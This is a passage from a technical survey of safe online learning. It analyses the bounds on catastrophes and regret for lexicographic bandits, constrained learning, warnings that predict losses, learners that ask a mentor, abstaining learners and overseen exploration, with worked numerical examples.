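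In one of Hüyük and Tekin's experiments, their algorithm, PF-LEX, eliminated the best of 20 options. A neighbouring option was worse by 0.025 on the most important objective, but PF-LEX treated the two as tied because its margin was 0.04. It then dropped the better option because the neighbour was ahead by 0.05 on the next objective. If the most important objective had been the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, this mistake would have caused 25 extra catastrophes per thousand rounds.

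*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two algorithms that eliminate options permanently. LexElim-Out compares the options on one objective at a time, in order of priority, and requires the number of options tied for best at each stage as an input. LexElim-In uses all the objectives from the start and requires $\lambda$ as an input. LexElim-In can sometimes eliminate a dangerous option because of its ordinary loss, before that option has ever failed.

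Suppose an option is riskier than the best one by 0.001 and loses 0.5 more in ordinary rounds. With ten options and 99 per cent confidence, the theorem for LexElim-In requires about 1.75 billion trials to eliminate it by its failures. If $\lambda=0$, the difference in ordinary loss reduces this to about 3,800 trials, with 3.8 expected catastrophes.

But $\lambda=0$ means that no riskier option reduces the ordinary loss. If another of the ten options reduces it by 0.5 and adds 0.001 to the risk, then $\lambda$ is at least 500. The number of trials grows with $(1+\lambda)^2$, so it rises to nearly a billion.

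The table gives the leading terms of the bounds on catastrophe regret, without constants or logarithms, for ten options and a million rounds. UCB-ADLO is the version of Xue and Cheng's method that doesn't require $\lambda$ as an input.

| Algorithm | Needs $\lambda$ | Order of the bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF-LEX | no | $(NT)^{2/3}$ | 46,000 |
| UCB-ADLO | no | $\sqrt N\,T^{2/3}$ | 32,000 |
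| ADLO | yes | $\sqrt{NT}$ | 3,200 |
| LexElim-In | yes | $\sqrt{NT}$ | 3,200 |

The omitted constants can be large. For SDLO, a simpler relative of ADLO, the published theorem allows about 468,000 catastrophes at 99 per cent confidence. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) lists extensions to contextual and linear bandits, in which a learner can use information about one option to predict another.

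All these bounds grow with $T$. The lexicographic order determines which option counts as best, but it doesn't help the learner find that option. If ordinary losses carry no information about risk, minimizing catastrophe regret is an ordinary bandit problem with losses of 0 and 1. The lower bound of Auer and colleagues still applies, so any learner has a regret of at least about 158 catastrophes on some problem.

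### Dropping every option that fails

The bandit bounds have to cover problems in which even the best option sometimes fails. If one option never fails and the learner has full information, it can get a much better result by running Hedge on ordinary losses alone and permanently dropping each option the first time that option fails.

The earlier proof still works. Dropping an option lowers the sum of the raw weights, so the upper estimate still holds. The lower estimate uses only the raw weight of the safe option, which the learner never drops. The ordinary regret against that option is therefore at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, or 1,073 in ordinary units. Each of the other nine options can fail only once before the learner drops it, so the expected number of catastrophes is at most nine.

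With a finite penalty of a million, the first-order bound allowed 5.4 catastrophes but an ordinary regret of 4.4 million. Treating catastrophes and ordinary losses as separate objectives lowers the bound on ordinary regret by a factor of about 4,100 but allows a few more catastrophes.

An adversary can bring the number of catastrophes close to nine. It assigns ordinary losses to all options except one until the learner has moved nearly all its weight to that option, then makes that option fail. It can repeat this until only the safe option is left. A learner that ignores ordinary losses and spreads its weight equally over the remaining options has at most 1.93 expected catastrophes, which is the lowest number any algorithm can guarantee. However, its ordinary regret may be almost a million. A designer who ranked the guarantees themselves lexicographically, with catastrophes first and ordinary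 regret second, would have to prefer this learner.

### Constraints that hold only on average

If every option fails at some point, this rule eventually drops all of them. A designer might then require only that the average failure rate stay below some limit. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves the impossibility result mentioned earlier, that a learner facing an adversary cannot always respect such a limit and still earn as much as the best fixed strategy that would have respected it in hindsight.

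In their example, the learner chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and the average penalty must not exceed 0:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Bottom row | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

If the adversary plays both columns equally often, a learner that always chose the top row would have an average penalty of 0 and a reward of 1 per round.

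The adversary plays the right column until the learner has chosen the top row in at most three quarters of all rounds. If the learner's share of top-row choices never falls that low, the learner exceeds the limit. When the share does fall that low, the adversary plays the left column for the same number of rounds. The two columns are then balanced and the benchmark is 1, but the learner has chosen the top row at most seven eighths of the time, so its average reward is at most 7/8. The adversary can repeat this forever. Mannor and colleagues prove that the learner can reach a lower benchmark, which in this game is 1/2 when the columns are balanced.

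The example depends on negative penalties, which let safe rounds offset later violations. Catastrophe counts are never negative, so if the limit is zero, a comparator that respects it on average cannot have a catastrophe in any round, and this obstacle does not arise. But if the designer accepts an average risk of $\tau$, a safe round counts as $-\tau$, and safe rounds can again offset catastrophes.

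*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) avoids the impossibility result by using a weaker comparator, which must stay within the budget over every window of $K$ rounds. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) covers problems in which decisions affect later situations. When an adversary sets the constraints, its algorithm has sublinear regret only against a fraction of the best possible reward.

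### How far and how often a learner violates a constraint

For continuous decisions, recent papers bound the total "hard" violation, which adds up violations without letting safe rounds offset them. In this setting, the learner receives the whole constraint function after each round.

The best known algorithm, by Vaze and Sinha, takes a gradient step on the ordinary loss and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints seen so far. On a single dial, each violation permanently rules out the stretch between the learner's setting and the nearest allowed point, and these stretches cannot add up to more than the dial's length $D$. If the constraint function has slope at most $G$, the total violation is therefore at most $GD$ for any number of rounds.

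The problem is harder with two dials. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that the total violation in this case is at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, or $400GD$ over a million rounds. In the proof, every violation shrinks either the area or the perimeter of the remaining safe region. Researchers had widely believed that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ must allow violations of the same order. Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the violation might stay constant as the number of rounds grows.

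A few months later, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) ruled this out themselves in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*. They prove that in $d$ dimensions the algorithm's violation can reach order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$, which is $T^{1/4}$ in two dimensions. In their proof, an adversary repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the safe region at the learner's current point. In two dimensions, over a million rounds, it makes on the order of 30,000 cuts, each as deep as a two-thousandth of the region's radius. They also cite an upper bound of order $\sqrt T$ by Sarkar and Sinha, which holds in any number of dimensions.

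A limit on total violation limits the number of catastrophes only if the constraint function measures the probability of catastrophe. Suppose instead that it measures how far a machine's dial is past a safe edge, and that the machine breaks down whenever the dial crosses that edge. The edge starts at 0.9 and moves down by 0.0000001 each round, while ordinary losses are lower at higher settings, so the learner keeps the dial close to the edge. The learner then causes a breakdown in nearly every round. After a million rounds, it has overstepped the edge by a total of only 0.1, well within the bound.

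### When every option carries some risk

In practice, hardly any option has a catastrophe probability of exactly zero. Suppose one option has a catastrophe probability of $10^{-6}$ per round and loses 1 in every round, while another has a probability of $10^{-6}+10^{-12}$ and loses nothing. The lexicographic order ranks the first option higher. Over a million rounds, choosing it adds 1,000,000 to the ordinary loss and reduces the expected number of catastrophes by $10^{-6}$.

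If a unit of loss is worth 14.20 dollars, as in the robotaxi example, the designer would pay 14.2 million dollars for this reduction. At that rate, preventing one death would cost 14.2 trillion dollars, a million times the official value. The price per death would rise without limit as the difference in risk shrank.

The learner would need on the order of $10^{18}$ trials to detect such a difference. Two estimated risks are rarely exactly equal, so if the learner ranked options by its estimates alone, random errors in the estimated risks would almost always decide the ranking, and ordinary loss would hardly ever matter.

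A defender of a lexicographic order can reply that nobody should apply it to differences in meaningless decimal places, and that priority rankings are useful in practice at a coarser scale. For example, Xue and colleagues mention laws that rank flood protection above irrigation and electricity generation in water planning. But a coarser ranking needs a rule for which differences to ignore.

### Thresholds and accumulated risk

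The designer could treat all risks below some threshold $\tau$ as equal and choose among them by ordinary loss. Neither of the two options described above has a risk below $10^{-6}$, so $\tau$ would have to be slightly higher for them to count as equal. Even with $\tau=10^{-6}$, a learner that takes almost the full permitted risk in each of a million independent rounds has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

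The effect of the threshold also depends on how the designer divides up decisions. A manoeuvre with a risk of $10^{-5}$ is above the threshold, but the same manoeuvre split into 20 steps, each with a risk of $5\times10^{-7}$, falls below it at every step.

Ignoring differences in risk below $\tau$, instead of risks below $\tau$, can also make the ranking cyclic. Suppose three options have risks of 0, $0.6\tau$ and $1.2\tau$, and each riskier option has a lower ordinary loss. The option at $0.6\tau$ beats the safe one, and the option at $1.2\tau$ beats the one at $0.6\tau$. But the safe option beats the one at $1.2\tau$, because their risks differ by more than $\tau$. Each option is beaten by another, so there is no best option.

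A designer can keep the risk from accumulating by setting a lower threshold for a longer horizon. If $\tau=\delta/T$, the risks over all $T$ rounds add up to at most $\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$ and a million rounds, the threshold is $10^{-8}$. If the designer does not know the horizon, the threshold in round $t$ can be $\delta/(t(t+1))$, since these thresholds add up to less than $\delta$ over any number of rounds. With $\delta=0.01$, the threshold falls to about $10^{-14}$ by round one million.

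This produces a meaningful safety claim if the learner knows which options are below the threshold. Finding this out by trial and error is impractical. As calculated earlier, confirming a risk below $10^{-8}$ takes about 300 times as many trials as the game has rounds. A longer game does not help when $\tau=0.01/T$, because the number of trials needed grows in proportion to $T$.

A designer can also set a risk budget for the whole game and let the learner decide when to use it. In *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026), the learner cannot exceed its budget for a resource because it switches to a "void action" just before the resource runs out. The algorithm may still violate its other constraints by a total of order $\sqrt T$.

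If each decision carried a $10^{-6}$ risk of catastrophe, a budget of 0.01 would last for 10,000 decisions. For the remaining 990,000 rounds, the learner would have to choose the void action, such as leaving a robotaxi parked. If each of those rounds adds a loss of 1, the ordinary loss is 990,000, almost as much as one catastrophe in the running example. The learner must also know the risk of each decision to subtract it from the budget, and the void action must be completely safe.

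## Extra information that brings the bound below one catastrophe

If only one of ten options is safe, an adversary can force 0.9 expected catastrophes on any learner in the first round alone. This floor assumes that the learner knows nothing about the losses before it chooses, has nobody to ask, must pick one of the ten options, and does real harm when it makes a mistake. For each assumption, researchers have proved guarantees that drop it. Some of these guarantees allow far less than one expected catastrophe, but each relies on information that someone has to supply and check.

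### Loss estimates before each choice

A network operator often knows that a route is down before sending anything over it. Standard algorithms make poor use of this warning because their guarantees typically require choosing every option with some positive probability. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir remove this requirement with a procedure that wraps around an existing algorithm such as Hedge or Exp3.

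Before each round, the learner receives an estimate $m_{t,i}$ and a margin $h_{t,i}$ for every option, and the option's loss is guaranteed to lie between $m_{t,i}-h_{t,i}$ and $m_{t,i}+h_{t,i}$. Let $j$ be the option whose lowest possible loss, $m_{t,i}-h_{t,i}$, is smallest. An option is "bad" if its lowest possible loss is above $j$'s highest possible loss, and "good" otherwise. The learner chooses the option the algorithm recommends if it is good, and chooses $j$ if it is bad.

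The algorithm then updates its weights with transformed losses:

$$\tilde\ell_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\ell_{t,i}-(m_{t,j}-h_{t,j})&\text{if }i\text{ is good},\\2h_{t,j}&\text{if }i\text{ is bad}.\end{cases}$$

A bad option's loss of a million may therefore enter the update as 1. Unlike a capped penalty, this doesn't leave out any harm that occurs, because the learner never plays the option in that round.

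The proof subtracts $m_{t,j}-h_{t,j}$ from every true loss in the round, which leaves the regret unchanged, and then compares these shifted losses with the transformed ones. The comparator's transformed loss is at most its shifted true loss, because a bad option's true loss is at least $m_{t,j}+h_{t,j}$. The learner's shifted true loss is at most the transformed loss of the recommended option, because $j$ loses at most $m_{t,j}+h_{t,j}$. The true regret is therefore at most the regret on the transformed losses. The transformed losses lie between 0 and $2(h_{t,i}+h_{t,j})$, so the bound depends on the margins and no longer on the size of the losses.

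Suppose a warning system identifies every option that is about to fail, and at least one option is safe in each round. The safe options have losses between 0 and 1, so their estimates and margins can all be 0.5, and every transformed loss lies between 0 and 1. Hedge's regret bound falls from $1{,}073M$ to 1,073 in ordinary units, and the learner has no catastrophes. Bandit feedback is also enough, because the learner can calculate a bad option's transformed loss without choosing it. The simpler Exp3 bound falls from $6{,}786M$ to 6,786.

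Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir also prove that the dependence on the margins is unavoidable in general. If each option's margin stays fixed at $h_i$ and none of the positive margins is too small compared with the rest, every learner has a worst-case regret of at least

$$c\sqrt{T\sum_i h_i^2}\quad\text{(bandit)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\sqrt{T\max_i h_i^2}\quad\text{(full information)},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. With full information, this matches their upper bound up to a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln N}$. The upper bound for bandits contains an extra term, $N h_{t,j}^2$, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could remove it.

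A vague warning therefore helps very little. If the system's only information about an option is that its loss will be between 0 and $M$, the option's lowest possible loss is 0, so it counts as good and the learner may choose it. Its margin is $M/2$, which makes the bound proportional to $M$ again. The designer could instead ban every option that might fail. That prevents catastrophes as long as some option is certainly safe, but a banned option may be the best one, and avoiding it can add up to 1 per round to the regret.

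Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir's other kind of extra information is the loss of one unspecified option, which the learner receives after choosing. This helps a bandit learner tell a network-wide failure from a bad route, but it comes too late to prevent a catastrophe in the same round.

The network operator can check the warnings against failures on routes that carried no traffic, so a missed warning during testing harms nobody. To keep the catastrophe count at 0.01 over a million rounds, the system can miss a failure in at most one in 100 million choices. As calculated earlier, confirming such a low rate takes about 300 million checks without a miss.

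### A mentor who can be asked

Many decisions have no warning system, but a person may know what to do. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner sees an input in each round, such as a traffic situation, and either acts or asks a mentor. The mentor shows the action they would take, and the learner takes it. The learner never observes how risky an action was, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

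Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the learner avoids a catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before, and let $\mu_t^m$ be the probability for the mentor's action on the same input. The regret is the difference between their chances of getting through the whole game:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^m-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, this is the learner's probability of causing one. Plaut and colleagues want its expected value to be subconstant, meaning that it tends to zero as $T$ grows, even in the worst case over mentors and risks. A learner's total risk cannot fall during a game, but the limit compares games of different lengths. A learner that knows it will play a longer game can be more careful from the start, so its total risk over that game can be smaller.

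A learner that can ask for help also has to know when an earlier answer applies to a new input. Plaut and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar safe actions. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for input $x'$ on input $x$, instead of the mentor's action for $x$, changes the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, for some constant $L$.

Even with this assumption, a learner's worst-case regret tends to 1 if its number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the adversary divides this interval into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a question in one section reveals nothing about the others. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle.

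Suppose $L=1$, the game has a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question, and there the learner guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so about 450,000 wrong actions add up to 11.25 expected catastrophes, if we count the risks as though the game continued after each catastrophe. The learner's chance of finishing the game without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor never causes one. The learner could ask once in every section, but the adversary could then use more sections. The adversary can't use too many, because the assumption about similar inputs limits the danger in narrow sections. With a million sections, the total risk could not exceed 0.5.

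The positive theorem therefore limits the complexity of the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each input. The policy must belong to a class that the learner knows and could learn in the standard online model. It is sufficient for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension $d$, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. Finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, is enough if the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

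The algorithm runs a version of Hedge in which each option is a policy. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever Hedge proposes an action that the mentor has never shown on a similar enough input. Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and asking about unfamiliar actions limits the risk from each. When the input is a single number, the algorithm takes at most on the order of 100 wrong actions in a million rounds, each with a risk of at most $0.0001L$, so the total risk is at most on the order of $0.01L$.

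If $n$ numbers describe the input, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table gives these values for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Numbers describing the input | Total regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The full regret bound also contains the factor $dL\ln T$. With $d=L=1$ and a single number, this factor raises the 0.01 to about 0.14, again ignoring constants, and bringing it back down to 0.01 takes about 12.5 billion rounds. This guarantee tightens as the game gets longer, whereas Hedge's bound on the number of catastrophes grows.

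Plaut and colleagues prove the same rate for the difference in summed risk, so the theorem also limits how far the learner's catastrophe count can exceed the mentor's. In units of loss, the bound is still proportional to $M$, but the factor multiplying $M$ now tends to zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) extend the result to environments where one action can permanently change which situations come later and the learner must also earn a reward. They prove that regret and the number of questions are both at most of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the guarantee for reward is sublinear instead of subconstant.

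All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk per round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million rounds, and low regret would mean that the learner does nearly as well. A company can estimate the mentor's risk from their record, although confirming a very small risk takes a very long record. If the mentor's answers contradict every policy in the assumed class, the class is wrong, but no number of answers can prove that it is right.

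The assumption about similar inputs is essential, but it is harder to check because nobody observes the probabilities it refers to. Suppose the mentor's action differs from the usual one only in a single tiny interval of inputs, and one wrong action there is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that asks too few questions will almost certainly miss the interval and then cause a catastrophe, even though such policies are easy to learn in the standard model when inputs are random. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that their algorithm needs to measure distances between inputs perfectly. They compare this to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

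### A safe default action

A learner without a mentor may still be able to abstain. In the model of Liaw and Plaut described earlier, the learner receives random inputs and chooses whether to abstain or commit on each one. Abstaining earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and has no lower limit on its reward. Committing means following a policy that works well in familiar situations. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and committing at the origin earns a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

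The earlier result, that a learner which always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret, takes one line to prove. If the reward for committing on input $x$ is $1-L\|x\|$, that regret is at least

$$\mathbb E\big[0-(1-L\|x\|)\big]=L\,\mathbb E\|x\|-1,$$

which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. Nothing the learner does later can reduce this. The result also applies if it abstains for some fixed number of rounds first, or commits with a fixed positive probability regardless of the input. UCB1, which begins by trying every option once, is careless in this sense.

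Caution does not always solve the problem. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from the origin. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in another it earns $1-LT$. The learner cannot tell these worlds apart until it commits, so its probability $q$ of ever committing is the same in both. If it commits in the bad world, it loses at least $LT-1$. If it never commits in the good world, it misses a total reward of $T$. Averaged over the two worlds, its expected regret is at least

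$$q\,\frac{LT-1}{2}+(1-q)\,\frac T2.$$

For $L=1$ and a million rounds, this is about 500,000 whatever the learner does, so sublinear regret is impossible.

If the distribution of inputs stays the same as the horizon $T$ grows, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It abstains on every input outside a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the origin. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until it can conclude from the observed rewards, with high confidence, that committing there does harm. After that it always abstains in that cube.

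Committing at distance $R$ can lose at most $LR$, because the reward at the origin is positive and falls by at most $L$ per unit. The algorithm therefore sets its own loss ceiling of about $L\ln T$, which is 13.8 for $L=1$ and a million rounds. This replaces an unbounded problem with an ordinary bounded one, at the cost of missing a reward of up to 1 for every input outside the region. With $\bar\nu(R)$ for the probability that an input is at distance $R$ or more, and $\sigma^2$ for the noise in the observed rewards, the regret is of order

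$$T^{1-\frac1{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}(L+\sigma^2)\quad\text{(inside the region)}\qquad\text{plus}\qquad\bar\nu(\ln T)\,T\quad\text{(outside it)}.$$

The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number $n$ of quantities that describe an input, and the learner has to test each cube it encounters. A learner that always abstains misses at most $T$. The last column of the table shows when the first term of the bound falls below $T$, with $L+\sigma^2=1$ and constants left out.

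| $n$ | First term grows like (without logarithms) | Cubes at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | Rounds until the bound beats always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{2/3}$ | 2,800 | $2.4\times10^7$ |
| 2 | $T^{3/4}$ | 600,000 | $10^{20}$ |
| 3 | $T^{4/5}$ | 44 million | $10^{39}$ |

This regret bound does not exclude a single very large loss. Even with $n=1$, it is about 1.9 million in a million-round game, which is enough to allow a catastrophe with a loss of a million. Protection against catastrophes comes from the loss ceiling, which depends on $L$. The radius of the trusted region does not depend on $L$, so if $L$ is above about 72,000, a loss of a million can occur inside the region.

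The radius also grows with the horizon. In a game of a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so a hazard 20 units from the origin is outside the trusted region. In a game of a billion rounds the radius is 20.7, so the learner may commit there. The hazard is just as dangerous, but its loss is now a smaller share of the total. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops counting as catastrophic if the horizon is long enough. So the sublinear guarantee still averages large losses over many rounds. A designer could fix the radius $R$ at a safe distance for every horizon, but the learner would miss up to $T\bar\nu(R)$ in reward, which is linear in $T$.

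The default action must also be safe in every situation. Staying parked may be safe for a robotaxi, but stopping in fast traffic is not. The company or a regulator can test the default by triggering it in many situations. The algorithm also needs to be given $L$ and the noise level. Engineers can estimate $L$ from inputs they have already tried, but they may miss a narrow region where the loss rises steeply. If the loss jumps, as when a bridge collapses above a certain load, no finite $L$ exists. Liaw and Plaut also warn that real inputs may drift over time.

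### Exploration that does no harm

A learner does not need to know in advance which options are safe if it can make its mistakes in a simulation or under an overseer who blocks dangerous actions. The earlier method of capping penalties and exploring wherever the risk might be high formalizes this idea. In each round, Exp3 picks an option. With some probability the learner explores that option, observing its reward and risk but earning nothing. Otherwise it deploys the option and observes nothing.

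Let $C$ be the chosen option's probability of catastrophe, $\tau$ the designer's risk tolerance and $z$ the cap on the penalty. The learner should explore with a probability of at least $C/(z\tau)$, or always if this exceeds 1. It does not know $C$ beforehand, so it relies on the estimates mentioned earlier, which are never too low. Its chance of causing a catastrophe in one round is therefore at most

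$$C\Big(1-\frac{C}{z\tau}\Big)\;\le\;\frac{z\tau}4,$$

with equality when $C=z\tau/2$. Over the whole game, the catastrophe count is at most $Tz\tau/4$. The proof sets $z=T^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million rounds, so a tolerance of $\tau=4\times10^{-9}$ limits the count to 0.01. This holds even if Exp3 learns nothing.

Learning does affect how much reward the learner earns. The $T^{5/6}$ bounds on regret and exploration steps do not contain $\tau$, so the designer can demand more safety without weakening them, but their constants are large. With ten options, a 1 per cent chance of error and estimates that are exactly right, the bound allows about 313,000 exploration steps in a million rounds. The regret bound is about 2.4 million, more than twice what the learner would lose by exploring in every round. The regret bound is smaller than the loss from always exploring only when there are more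 than about 100 million rounds.

The total of the estimates also must not be far too high. If it were ten times too high, the bound would allow exploration in every round. An auditor could check for this by comparing the estimates with the risks observed during exploration. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous and harder to find, because the learner then deploys the option more often and observes nothing when it deploys.

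The learner must also observe the risk $C$ during exploration, although Plaut and colleagues consider it unrealistic to observe such probabilities. If the learner saw only whether each simulated run failed, the capped penalty would be 10 in a fraction $C$ of the runs and 0 in the others, and a risk of $4\times10^{-8}$ would have almost no effect on Exp3. A failure with that probability happens on average once in 25 million runs, and the learner would need an estimate precise enough to detect such a risk at each of its roughly 300,000 exploration steps.
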